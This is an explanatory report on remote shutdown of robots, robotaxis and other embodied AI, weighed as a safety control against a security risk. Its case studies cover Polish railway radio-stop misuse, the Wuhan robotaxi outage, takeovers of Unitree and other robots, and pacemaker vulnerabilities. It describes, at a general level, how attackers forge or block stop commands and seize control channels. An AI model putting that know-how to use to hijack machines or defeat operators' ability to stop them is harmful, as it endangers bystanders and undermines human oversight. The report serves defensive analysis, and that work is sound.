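# Remote shutdown of robots and other embodied AI as a safety control and a security risk

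## What is remote shutdown, and why can it both protect and harm?

Remote shutdown means stopping a machine from a distance over a communication link. Robots, vehicles and drones that run on AI now work in public places with nobody from the operating company nearby, so a remote command may be the only quick way for a person to intervene. Someone who misuses that command can strand the machine, and may be able to do more serious harm through the same link.

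A sidewalk delivery robot may be heading for a crowd outside a stadium while its operator sits in another city. Such remote supervision is ordinary. Serve Robotics had more than 2,000 delivery robots at the end of 2025. According to its annual report for that year, remote supervisors watch the fleet over mobile connections and video, and help at crossings or when a robot cannot find its way. Outside vendors do some of the remote piloting, partly from centres outside the United States. The newest robots can reach 11 miles per hour (18 kilometres per hour), or about five metres per second.

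To stop the robot, the operator has to receive the video, notice the crowd and send a command, which has to cross the mobile network before the robot can accept it and brake. Operators also spend less time watching. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reports that one operator in Seoul can now oversee more than 20 delivery robots, up from two or three at the start, and that the monitoring system assigns the operator a task only when a robot needs help. This is a sensible use of staff, since the robots cover 99.2 percent of their distance unaided, but a robot that misreads a crowd and raises no alarm may have nobody watching it.

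Now suppose that the robot is halfway across a road, and the command to stop comes from a stranger.

### Stopping, correcting and being safe

Embodied AI senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, vehicle or drone. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, give package delivery as an existing example, and concede that the term is partly a marketing device to set newer products apart from traditional robotics. But there is also a real difference. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, reserve the term for systems whose learned perception and planning run in a continuous loop with physical action, which excludes an arm that repeats a programmed path. Engineers can put a fence around a programmed path, but a learned system may do something nobody planned for, which is much of the reason for wanting to interrupt it.

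The oldest way to interrupt a machine is the emergency stop, which lets a person end a dangerous motion or process at once. ISO (2006), the international standards body, defined it as a function that a single human action sets off to avert or reduce hazards to people, machinery or work in progress. ANSI, the American standards institute, explains that under the 2015 edition of the same standard, the function should be available at all times and the machine must not run again until someone resets it. Anyone who can reach the button can therefore press it without a password or other credential.

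A physical stop button works badly for machines that move. The button may be out of reach, or the robot may be under way and impossible to approach, as Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety* points out. A remote stop lets someone who is not at the machine stop it over a communication link. That person may still be nearby. RoboticsTomorrow's *FORT Robotics Launches Wireless E-Stop Pro* (2026), a product announcement, describes a wearable device that sends a stop command from up to 200 metres away. A person on the same site can often still see the machine, but an operator in another city sees only what the cameras show, and there is no one physically present whose identity could confirm that the command is genuine.

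Remote correction means changing a deployed machine's software, settings or limits over a communication link, such as by lowering its top speed in one district or replacing a faulty model that mistakes glass doors for open ones. A developer who finds a dangerous flaw in 2,000 robots would much rather correct it than leave them all parked. But an attacker who captures the correction channel can do far more than one who can only stop the robots, because a correction can change what a robot does next.

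Both tools aim at a safe state, the condition in which a machine poses the least danger. For most factory equipment this is simple. Pilz's *fault tolerance* describes the usual safe state of today's safety control systems as power off, with all hazardous movement stopped (Pilz sells such systems, but the description is conventional). But *What is Safe state?*, an Instrumentation Tools forum page on industrial process control, warns that some processes are safe only while they keep running, and that others must go through several steps before they are safe. Similarly, a robot in the middle of a crossing is safest once it reaches the far pavement, but a stop command would leave it in the road.

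### Who may send the command

Pressing a stop button requires being physically present, so a stop command sent over a link needs other safeguards, which engineers divide into authentication and authorization. Authentication means proving who sent a command and that it was not altered. Authorization means deciding what an authenticated sender is allowed to do; NIST, the American standards agency, defines it as a right or permission to use a system's resources. IEEE stresses in *Authorization* that people who have proved their identity may still be barred from a particular action. For example, a remote supervisor might have permission to stop the robot on the screen, but not to stop every robot in the city or to install software on any of them.

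A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker could try to enter it, cause an effect on it or extract data from it (NIST, *attack surface*). Adding a remote stop therefore enlarges the attack surface even if nobody ever breaks in through it. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts the places where an attacker could first make part of a system untrustworthy into twelve surfaces, from the model's supply chain to the control of execution. The halt and freeze logic belongs to the last of these, so it is a target as well as a safety device. The survey covers 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences, and finds comparatively little work on networking and middleware (the software that passes messages between a robot's parts), which remote commands have to cross. As the survey acknowledges, these counts measure researchers' attention.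 They do not estimate how often real attackers try.

A backdoor is a way into a system that bypasses its normal access checks, left on purpose or by neglect, though critics of remote shutdown sometimes use the word for any remote shutdown function. In NIST's definition of *backdoor*, the defining feature is lack of documentation. A government definition in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* describes a mechanism that circumvents security controls and is typically unauthorized and hidden. Together, these definitions provide three tests for a remote function: whether the maker has disclosed it, whether every command has to pass the access checks, and whether the machine's owner has agreed to it.

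A remote reset for factory machines shows how a system can pass the first two. *Gateway to the danger zone*, from the German institute Fraunhofer AISEC, describes a design that lets an operator clear a safety stop from elsewhere. The system authenticates the operator, shows video of only the relevant machine, and enables the reset after all safety and security checks succeed. The operator then confirms in two steps, which makes an accidental restart less likely. Anyone can read how the system works, but knowing that the function exists is not enough to use it. Consent would depend on the factory that installs it.

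Real products can pass one test and fail another. A stop function described in the manual is disclosed, but if it accepts a password shared by every unit, it is hardly better than a backdoor in practice. If the maker never mentions a well-guarded shutdown, the owner cannot plan for it or watch for its misuse. A function that passes all three tests can still be insecure, because a thief with a valid credential also gets through the checks.

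### Wrongful stops and failed stops

Every remote shutdown design can fail in two ways. A wrongful stop is one that should not have happened, whether an attacker, an insider or a fault caused it. A failed stop is one that was needed but did not happen.

Checks that guard against wrongful stops can also delay or block necessary ones. If the delivery robot obeyed a stop command from anyone, no rescuer would be blocked for lack of a credential, but any prankster with suitable equipment could halt it. Authentication makes stopping the robot harder for the prankster, but also for a police officer who has no account or an operator whose credential expired that morning. A second confirmation makes accidental stops rarer, but if it takes two seconds, a robot at top speed travels another ten metres before it begins to brake. These checks, which can be slow or broken when someone needs the robot to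 halt, also set the remote stop apart from the emergency stop defined in standards, which must work with a single action and be available at all times.

Whether a wrongful stop or a failed stop is worse depends on the machine and the situation, so any fixed rule for how easily a machine should stop will sometimes be wrong. If a delivery robot stops wrongly on an empty pavement, a meal arrives late. If it stops on a curb ramp, it blocks a person in a wheelchair, and Serve Robotics lists obstructed ramps and pathways among its legal risks. A robot that fails to stop in front of a crowd can injure someone.

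Good engineering can reduce both errors at once, most directly by making the robot depend less on the link. Serve Robotics builds its robots to brake on their own. If a supervisor unintentionally puts a robot at risk of a collision, the robot should override the command and stop, and a mechanical brake should halt it if power, electronics or computing fail. A late remote stop then matters less, and a bad driving command can do less damage. However, the company describes the override as protection against supervisors' mistakes. It might not protect against someone who had gained control of the robot's software, because an attacker who can rewrite that software could disable the override.

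### Five ways the channel can go wrong

Safety engineers traditionally deal with random faults, and security engineers with deliberate attacks. Feng and colleagues argue that in embodied AI the two often have the same consequences, since an attacker's light pulse and a stray reflection can blind a sensor in the same way. Similarly, when a robot shuts down remotely and blocks people's way, they cannot tell whether an attack or a bug stopped it, and the operator may not know either.

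An outsider who sends a stop command can cause a wrongful stop. Guarding this command less carefully than steering is a mistake wherever standing still is dangerous, though designers may be tempted to do so because stopping sounds harmless. An attacker who can repeat the command can also keep a machine out of service for as long as the weakness lasts.

**An outsider blocks a stop.** Authentication cannot prevent this, because it can prove who sent a message but cannot make the message arrive. The designer has to decide in advance what the machine does when it loses the link. If it keeps working, blocking the link causes a failed stop. If it halts, as machines that need a regular "heartbeat" signal to keep working may do, an outsider can cause wrongful stops by blocking the link, without forging anything.

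**Someone uses the channel to take control.** A link that carries stop commands may also carry driving commands and software, so an attacker who gets in could do more than stop the machine. *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, a study of embodied systems from late 2025, found that weaknesses around the model can undo its safety "even when the model itself behaves exactly as designed" (*Beyond Model Jailbreak*, 2025). Its recommendations include authenticated control channels and clear rules about who owns a device. A channel that can carry only a stop command would be much less useful to such an attacker, but it couldn't be used for remote correction.

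**An insider misuses it.** Employees and contractors already hold valid credentials, so authentication does not stop them. Authorization can limit how much one person can do, and records can show afterwards who did it. Serve Robotics' annual report lists insider misuse as a risk and notes that many of its staff and partners work remotely, some of them abroad. Risk sections describe what could happen, partly to protect the company in court, so the listing is evidence only of exposure. The report also says the company does not believe cyberattacks have done it material damage so far.

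**A fault can shut down a whole fleet.** A fleet command reaches many machines at once, which is useful when a dangerous flaw affects all of them, but a mistaken command reaches them all too. A fleet-wide stop doesn't require an attacker. Serve Robotics warns that the loss or poor performance of a single outside supplier's component could ground its entire fleet. ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) describes a mild case of a shared fault, in which a deployment error made several robots reroute simultaneously and block a pavement. A wrongful stop is a nuisance when a service has one robot, but with thousands on the streets it could become a traffic problem in every city where they operate.

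### Why the stakes are higher than for a chatbot

Shutting down a robot can be more dangerous than shutting down a chatbot, which at worst leaves a sentence unfinished. A robot is a heavy object that may be holding something or still rolling after an operator cuts it off. Hannover Messe's *The Robot is stuck in the Net* (2026), an article from the industrial trade fair, describes robots as vulnerable computers with more torque.

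Liu and colleagues explain that a text model's harmful output typically remains information, whereas in a robot the same output can pass through planning and control software and become a collision or a dropped load. Small errors can also build up, because each movement changes what the robot observes next, and defences have to work within strict time limits. Feng and colleagues treat recovery as a separate part of safety because physical actions are typically irreversible. Software without a body can also do serious harm, and Perlo and colleagues accept that many of the risks of embodied AI extend those of virtual systems. But a body adds the risk of direct and immediate physical damage, which strengthens the case for being able to stop the machine from a distance and also increases the harm that could result if the wrong person can do so.

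Makers of medical implants faced this choice before robot makers did. A patient with a pacemaker or an implanted defibrillator may collapse far from the clinic that knows the device. A doctor who has never treated the patient may then need to change its settings within minutes, but an attacker must never be able to do so. Switching the device off is not a safe default, because the patient may depend on it. Researchers, manufacturers and regulators have argued publicly about this access since 2008, and their debate is the longest public record of people weighing the risk of a failed rescue against the risk of a successful attack.

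## What has happened when stop functions and remote access were misused or failed?

The clearest cases of someone misusing a remote stop come from outside medicine, from a railway and a car dealership. Among robots, a fleet of driverless taxis in Wuhan stopped in traffic with no known attacker, and security researchers have repeatedly taken over robots in tests. Such tests harm nobody and can prove that an attack is possible, but they give little idea of how often real attackers try one.

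### Trains that anyone with a radio could stop

Poland's railways have an emergency function called radio-stop, a radio signal that makes trains within range brake at once. On the night of 25 to 26 August 2023, someone sent it without permission in West Pomerania, in north-west Poland, and delayed more than 20 services. Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) reports that railway staff also heard the Russian national anthem and a speech by Vladimir Putin over their radios that weekend. On Sunday, several trains stopped in Podlaskie, on the opposite side of the country. Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio-stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi* reports that unauthorised signals had halted another 25 trains in four more provinces by 1 p.m. on Tuesday.

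The trains could not check who was sending the radio-stop signal. Niebezpiecznik, a Polish cybersecurity site cited by Notes from Poland, pointed out that the signal is unencrypted and needs no authentication, and that the instructions for producing it are public. The site refused to call the incidents hacking because nobody had broken into anything. Radio-stop was hardly a backdoor either, since nothing about it was secret and it had no access checks to bypass.

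There is a safety argument for that openness, since someone who sees a blocked track needs to halt every nearby train immediately. Ireneusz Merchel, then president of the track operator PKP PLK, said that the system had prevented many dangerous events. He also conceded that misuse was relatively frequent and that the August 2023 incidents were not the first, although so many in a row did need explaining. He said a false signal typically delayed a passenger train by anywhere from under a minute to about 15 minutes. If those figures are right, the railway had been accepting many minor disruptions from wrongful stops to avoid a rare but very harmful failed stop, which is reasonable as long as the disruptions stay minor.

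The false radio-stop alarms in Poland did little harm, partly because people were on hand to undo them. According to Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń radio-stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok*, the dispatcher contacts the driver at once and they establish whether the alarm came from their area. If it did not, the trains set off again within minutes. An attacker could also use the radio-stop signal only to halt trains, not to drive them or change the signals ahead of them. In the Reuters report *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*, PKP PLK stressed that radio-stop is not part of the traffic control system.

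Merchel went further and said that such incidents never affect safety. Poland's internal security agency, ABW, considered a later series much more dangerous. Its *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku* (2025) reports that officers in Wrocław caught a 57-year-old man on 3 April 2025 as he tried to stop another train. The agency said that he had been halting trains on the city's bridges since March 2024 and that this risked a large-scale transport disaster. The operator was calming passengers and the agency was announcing an arrest, so both had an interest in how the danger looked. Neither account mentions an injury. The Wrocław case also shows how hard it can be to find the sender of an anonymous signal, since the stops went on for more than a year and five services worked on the case.

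Police made the Podlaskie arrests much faster, detaining two men, aged 24 and 29, in a flat in Białystok on the same Sunday. Polskie Radio's *Polish police fires officer suspected of unauthorised stopping of trains* (2023) reported that the older man was a serving police officer and that the force dismissed him within days. Prosecutors charged both men with offences that carry up to eight years in prison. A deputy interior minister suspected an attempt to destabilise the country before the October election, while Niebezpiecznik thought pranksters were more likely.

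Replacing the signal has taken far longer than catching the suspects. In August 2023 Merchel promised to speed up the switch from analogue to digital radios, which would cost about 200 million zloty in total. Train companies would pay most of that, because every company that runs trains has to change its equipment as well. By January 2025 PKP PLK had started replacing 500 old radio sets and planned to begin studying a version of the signal that would be harder to imitate, according to a letter to parliament from the Polish infrastructure ministry (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). PKP PLK could switch the analogue system off completely only once GSM-R, a digital radio network for railways, was running. The ministry could give no date for that, because PKP PLK and its contractor were in mediation over the schedule.

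GSM-R went live on the first Polish sections in December 2025. PKP Polskie Linie Kolejowe's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026) announced eleven more sections for February, which would bring the total to about 1,500 kilometres, and said that the network greatly reduces the risk of unauthorised alarms. The ministry's letter had described a programme of about 13,800 kilometres. In October 2026 the operator finished testing GSM-R on the Central Railway Line, a main north–south route, according to netTG.pl's *PLK zakończyły testy łączności GSM-R na CMK* (2026). So more than three years after the stops, much of the network probably still depends on the old signal. Adding authentication to a working emergency system means replacing transmitters and receivers across many companies while keeping an emergency stop available to trains.

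### A former employee and more than 100 cars

Texas Auto Center, a dealership in Austin, Texas, fitted cars with devices that could remotely prevent them from starting, and using the system required a valid password. The system was for repossession, according to The Independent's *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over internet*. On 17 March 2010 police arrested a 20-year-old whom the dealership had dismissed. Police said he had used a former colleague's password to disable the starters and set off the horns of more than 100 cars, according to Carlton's (2010) Associated Press report, *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*.

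Owners had to call tow trucks, and some missed work and lost pay. A police spokeswoman, also quoted in CBS News' *Did Internet Hacker Disable 100 Cars?*, said the owners had not known what was going on with their vehicles. Police charged the man with felony breach of computer security. These reports all rest on what police said at the time of the arrest, so they are better evidence of what happened to the cars than of who did it.

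The former employee used the password of someone who still needed access, so closing the former employee's own account would not have prevented this. Authentication proved only that the sender knew a password. Authorization was the weaker point, because one employee's login could reach more than 100 cars. A daily limit on how many cars one account could disable would have spared most of the owners while still letting the dealer repossess a car.

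The device limited the damage in one respect, because it kept parked cars from starting. The reports describe people stuck at home or at work, but mention no car losing power on a motorway. After the dealership reset the passwords, investigators soon traced the access to the suspect, according to Engadget's *Disgruntled auto salesman bricks cars with remote kill-switch*. An online service with user accounts can leave such a trail, whereas the Polish radio signal did not identify its sender.

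### Robotaxis that stopped in Wuhan

The largest stop of embodied AI among these cases had no known attacker. At 20:57 on 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, began to halt on main roads and elevated expressways in Wuhan. The time comes from a city traffic police notice reported in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 vehicles were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by system failure, police say*.

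Police reported no injuries and said passengers had got out safely. According to GDN Online, the same officer said the doors could open but some passengers hesitated to get out because of the heavy traffic around them. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes passengers stranded for hours and online videos in which other vehicles had run into the back of stationary taxis.

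Passengers who asked for help had very different experiences. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) retells the account one passenger gave to Chinese media. A message on the car's screen asked him to stay inside and said staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes he pressed the emergency button, reached an agent within seconds, heard that there was a network fault, and left through a door that opened normally. Another passenger was disconnected each time he pressed the button and needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) from 凤凰网, a large Chinese news portal. A help line designed for the occasional stuck car may be unable to handle a hundred at once.

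The only official explanation so far is the police's preliminary finding of a "system failure". On 2 April a city transport official said the results of the investigation would be public. In September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed what caused the failure or what it had changed.

A July commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives a more specific but unofficial explanation. It says the cars lost communication with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimum risk" rule that made each car stop where it was. The commentary names no source for this, but the explanation fits what the first passenger heard about a network fault and an industry insider's early suggestion that a built-in safety check was responsible. If it is correct, the cars followed a safety rule that was wrong for the road, and an attacker could presumably have stopped them the same way by blocking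 the connection.

Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan on 1 April. China also suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months and had resumed them by late July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*). Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan in early August, mainly in outlying districts with simpler traffic. The more lasting remedy may be a mandatory national standard whose final draft was ready in June. According to the July commentary, it would require a car's onboard system to work out a reasonable response when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

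A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 also made robotaxis from Waymo, Google's sister company, stall and block traffic, according to eWeek's *Baidu Robotaxi Failure Strands Riders in Wuhan* (2026). Railways have the same problem. On 23 June 2026, a breakdown of GSM-R, the technology that Poland is installing to keep out false alarms, halted trains all over Germany for about two hours, according to Niezalezna.pl's *Awaria sparaliżowała niemiecką kolej. Pociągi stanęły w całym kraju* (2026). Only authorised people can use the network, but every train still depends on it. Rzeczpospolita's *Tajemnicza awaria w Niemczech. Przestały jeździć pociągi* (2026) reported that the German trains waited in stations. Losing contact there is much safer than in the middle of an expressway.

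### Robots that researchers have taken over

The best-known takeover demonstrations involve Unitree, a Chinese company that makes robot dogs and humanoids. Many researchers can afford its robots, which is one reason so many of the published flaws are Unitree's. The security researcher Andreas Makris first found a backdoor in the Go1, an older robot dog. The backdoor was a remote access service that Unitree had not documented, so it failed the test of disclosure.

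In September 2025 Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a second problem, in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up a robot's Wi-Fi. It affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that an attacker within Bluetooth range could gain complete control, and that one compromised robot could infect others nearby. The researchers' published demonstration only restarted a robot. Makris warned that a real attacker could also block updates to the robot's firmware (its built-in software) without the owner noticing. Unitree could then no longer fix the compromised robots remotely.

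The flaw affected so many models because every unit had the same built-in Bluetooth key (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025, *Cybersecurity AI*). Anyone who extracted the key from one robot had it for all of them, whereas a separate key for each robot would have limited the breach to one machine. The researchers also found that the G1 regularly sent data about its battery, joints and software to servers in China without notifying its operator. They argue that the robot could be used for covert surveillance, but concede that their limited inspection did not confirm that it sent sound or video this way.

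They call the G1's security design the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. When they compare it with the rest of the industry, they even say it has no built-in secrets, which contradicts their own main finding. Mayoral-Vilches also founded Alias Robotics, a company that sells robot security. The shared key is still a concrete finding that doesn't depend on how the G1 compares with its rivals.

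Unitree handled the 2025 report badly. The researchers first contacted the company in May, and by July it had stopped answering. On 29 September, nine days after the researchers went public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to switch off Bluetooth and keep their robots on an isolated network until the fixes arrived. This advice is sensible, but following it may also cut the robot off from the maker's updates.

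A year later, another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, took over a G1, again through its Bluetooth setup. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that the attack needed neither pairing nor a password. It worked partly because a Unitree cloud service gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. Laflamme believes the attack could spread from robot to robot, but he tested this with only two robots in one room.

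Unitree responded much better this time. It fixed the cloud service in July 2026, before Laflamme published his findings in August, and paid him $6,700 in rewards. On 1 September it released firmware 1.5.5.0, which reportedly blocks the rest of the attack, although Laflamme has not checked this. The public evidence that Unitree fixed the 2025 flaws is mainly its own statement.

Other makers' robots have similar weaknesses. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) describes tests that the security firm helped with. Starting from one robotic lawnmower, researchers found that they could command any of 267 connected mowers, because the whole fleet used the same login details. They also found that a wearable powered exoskeleton accepted motor commands from a stranger up to 70 metres away. A window-cleaning robot let an outsider switch off its suction while it was working, and "off" may well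 be the most dangerous command for a machine that clings to glass.

The flaws in Shark's robot vacuums were similar but on a larger scale. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a researcher used a credential from one vacuum to control a second one that he had also bought. He then watched the network for a day and saw about 674,000 machines give a reply that he associated with the vulnerable function. He did not try to control them, so that figure measures possible exposure. Because the vacuums were exposed through a central service, SharkNinja, the maker, could protect them all at once by repairing the fault on its own servers in July 2026, without owners having to install anything.

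The most serious finding for a remote stop concerns the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics used by armed forces and security teams. An advisory from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, lists three flaws. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it or trigger its emergency stop without logging in, a stranger could join the operator's session unnoticed, and an attacker on the local network could shut the real operator out and prevent them from regaining control. The third flaw would also leave the operator unable to stop the robot over that link. INCIBE reported no fix.

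### Why so few attacks on robots are on record

None of these robot disclosures describes a victim. Modern Robotics & A.I. notes that there is no public evidence of criminals using the Shark flaw. IEEE Spectrum knew of no major public exploit for a commercial humanoid before September 2025, when researchers disclosed one they had developed themselves. IOActive infected robots with ransomware in 2018 as a demonstration. To show how robots can harm people, the firm cites a death at an Alabama factory in 2016, which happened when an industrial robot restarted. It does not attribute the death to an attack. The cases in which someone deliberately misused a remote stop and disrupted people's lives involved ordinary cars and trains with drivers.

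There are now good figures on weaknesses in robots, but they do not count attacks. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with links to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a database of published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Of 255 flaws specific to robots, attackers could exploit 167 over a network without a login or any action by the user. The group had confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127, or about half, compared with 90 percent for AI software. It judged that 81 could have serious effects on physical safety, but stresses that this is its own analysis and that these are not proven attacks. The totals depend on which robots researchers can afford to buy and take apart.

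Few attacks have been recorded, perhaps because criminals have had little to gain from robots so far. Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed, or a company may have treated one as a breakdown and kept quiet. IEEE Spectrum notes that robot companies barely discuss security in public, and the cause of the Wuhan stop was still undisclosed five months later. The record is therefore not enough to estimate confidently how common attacks are.

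It is probably also a poor guide to the next few years, because attacking a robot now takes less skill. In IOActive's tests, an AI agent started with only each product's name and access to it. People guided the agent and stepped in when it reached the makers' servers, and it found 38 vulnerabilities in the mower, the exoskeleton and the window cleaner. IOActive, which sells security assessments and so benefits from alarm, also reports that none of the three robots had the basic protections it had recommended in 2017. The exoskeleton's maker told the researchers that it was not pursuing vulnerability reports.

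## How did medical devices come to weigh remote access against attack?

Doctors can adjust many heart implants by radio, without surgery. Since 2008, researchers have repeatedly shown that a stranger might be able to do the same, though no one is publicly known to have harmed a patient by deliberately attacking an implant. Doctors, manufacturers and regulators have therefore had to decide how much remote access to give up, and how much risk to accept from security fixes, to prevent such an attack.

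### What the devices do and why they have a radio

A pacemaker sends electrical pulses to a heart that beats too slowly or stops. An implanted defibrillator ends dangerously fast rhythms with pacing or an electric shock, and the models that the American Hospital Association (2018) describes can also pace a slow heart. An insulin pump, which people with diabetes wear outside the body, delivers insulin throughout the day.

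A defibrillator or an insulin pump is no safer to switch off than a pacemaker. A person with a defibrillator may need a shock at any moment. Too much insulin from a pump causes low blood sugar, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

When surgeons implanted the first Medtronic pacemakers in 1960, a doctor who wanted to change the pacing rate had to push a screwdriver through the patient's skin and turn a dial. Today the doctor uses a clinical programmer, a console that reads the implant's data and changes its settings by radio. Many patients also have a home monitor, which collects data from the implant on a schedule and sends them to a website for the clinic. Park (2014), in *Security Mechanism Based on Hospital Authentication Server for Secure Application*, points out that the home monitor, unlike the programmer, cannot change the implant's settings.

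Doctors could get diagnostic information from a pacemaker remotely, but a patient who needed new settings still had to come in. A medic interviewed for *Implantable Smart Technologies (IST)* thought this was because pacemaker companies feared being liable if someone compromised a device.

A more recent Chinese project partly relaxes this rule. In *Cloud Follow-Up in Patients With Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices*, a specialist operates the programmer over a 5G link while medical staff stay beside the patient. One check, a capture test, briefly changes the pacing to see whether the heart still responds to it. Early in the study, the link sometimes lagged by up to three seconds. During such a gap, the programmer ends the test and restores the original settings, as it would if the specialist had let go of the button. The specialist can work remotely only because the staff in the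 room can start emergency pacing with a switch if the patient's heart fails to respond.

### Does monitoring from a distance help patients?

Home monitoring of heart implants can reveal an irregular rhythm or a weak battery between appointments. The *2021 ISHNE/ HRS/ EHRA/ APHRS collaborative statement on mHealth in Arrhythmia Management* (Varma, Cygankiewicz and colleagues, 2021), written for four heart rhythm societies, calls remote follow-up of these implants the standard of care.

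Trials of remote monitoring have had mixed results. TRUST, which Varma led, found that automatic monitoring could safely replace some routine clinic visits. The benefit was mostly convenience and lower cost. IN-TIME found that patients with heart failure did better when their clinics monitored the implants remotely. REM-HF, a British trial also in heart failure patients, found no such improvement. Patients with remote monitoring died or had unplanned heart-related hospital stays about as often as those without it.

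Varma and colleagues suggest a plausible reason for such differences. They say remote monitoring improved outcomes where it was part of a clear procedure and everyone knew who would look at the data and what would happen next. An alert does little good if it sits unread for a week, so the harm from disconnecting a patient's monitor depends a good deal on how well the clinic uses the data.

In all of these trials, the benefit came from reading the implant's data and did not depend on doctors changing its settings remotely. This is a good argument for keeping permission to read the data separate from permission to change the settings.

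### The 2008 study and the vice president's defibrillator

The public debate began with a laboratory study by Halperin and colleagues (2008), *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*. They worked out part of the radio communication of a defibrillator that also worked as a pacemaker and had been on the American market since 2003, then used that knowledge to attack the device. According to *Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder* (Denning, Kohno and Fu, 2008), an attacker could read the patient's name and diagnosis, turn off the therapies, or induce fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping properly and that defibrillators are mainly meant to end.

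The researchers carried out their attacks in a laboratory, not on a patient. The defibrillator's radio was meant to communicate with a programming device close to the body, so the danger they demonstrated came from someone near the patient. The study could not show how likely anyone was to attempt such an attack.

Stronger checks would have shortened an implant's battery life, because encryption and authentication use power. Park puts that life at five to seven years, and replacing a dead battery requires another operation. An attacker could drain the battery even faster by making the implant check credentials repeatedly. Halperin and colleagues therefore also looked for "zero-power" defences, which take nothing from the battery. Denning and colleagues were already concerned that security would keep out a doctor in an emergency.

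In 2007, doctors disabled the wireless features of US Vice President Dick Cheney's implanted heart device to guard against an attack. Cheney tells the story in *Heart*, a book he wrote with his doctor, and Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix* retells it. He also described the decision in a 2013 television interview, which brought the idea of hacking an implant to a wide audience.

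The choice made sense for Cheney, who was an unusually attractive target and presumably never far from medical help. Most patients have few enemies with the skill to attack an implant, and they may live hours from the clinic that looks after it. His case is therefore a poor model for them, though it is good evidence that his doctors took the threat seriously.

### A short seller and a home monitor

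In August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters published a report on security flaws that MedSec, a security company, had found in heart devices from the American manufacturer St. Jude Medical. According to SecurityWeek's *St. Jude Medical Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers Over Security Vulnerabilities*, publishing the flaws was part of a plan to short sell St. Jude's shares, a bet that their price would fall. St. Jude contested the claims and sued for defamation in a federal court in Minnesota (The Washington Times, 2017).

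Neither side was neutral, since alarm about St. Jude's devices would benefit Muddy Waters and MedSec and hurt St. Jude. In January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warned of vulnerabilities in St. Jude's implants and in the company's home monitor, the Merlin@home transmitter. It later described the flaws as confirmed. This settled the most important question: Muddy Waters and MedSec had a bad motive, but they were right that the devices were vulnerable. The FDA may not have confirmed everything in the Muddy Waters report.

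The transmitter flaw undermined the division between reading from an implant and writing to it. Menon (2026), in *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, explains that someone who exploited the flaw could reach the implant and alter its programming, which might drain the battery or cause wrong pacing or shocks. If a monitor is "read-only" merely because its own software never sends a write command, an attacker who takes over the monitor can remove that restriction, so the implant itself has to reject write commands from the monitor.

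Patients only had to keep the transmitter connected to the company's network, and it would receive a software patch automatically. The FDA had known of a possible problem since 2016 but did not warn the public until this patch was available. Waiting spared patients from worrying about a flaw they could do nothing about. But when the FDA later consulted patients, they said they wanted to hear of a threat as soon as someone had identified it, even if no remedy existed yet.

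### 465,000 pacemakers and a three-minute update

The pacemakers also needed a repair, which was much harder. Abbott, which had bought St. Jude in January 2017, released new firmware for them at the end of August. About 465,000 people in the United States had an affected model, and the security company Bitdefender put the total at about 745,000 pacemakers.

CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes three weaknesses. An attacker within radio range could get past the authentication and send commands to the pacemaker. The attacker could also drain its battery by repeatedly waking its radio, since the pacemaker did not limit these requests. Two of the older model families also sent patient information without encryption. An attack would have taken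 a high level of skill. Researchers had demonstrated one in public, but nobody had published the software for it.

The new firmware limited the commands a pacemaker would accept by radio and protected it from being woken repeatedly. News reports called the campaign a recall, but Fortune (2017) explained that the FDA advised against removing the pacemakers. Patients instead went to a clinic, where a doctor or technician installed the update by placing a wired wand over the implant. The pacemaker ran in backup mode at a fixed 67 beats per minute for about three minutes, then returned to the patient's own settings.

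Abbott corrected the home monitors over a network and the pacemakers in person. The pacemaker updates were slow because every patient who wanted one had to go to a clinic. But a faulty update could not have spread to every patient overnight, and the person installing it would see at once if something went wrong.

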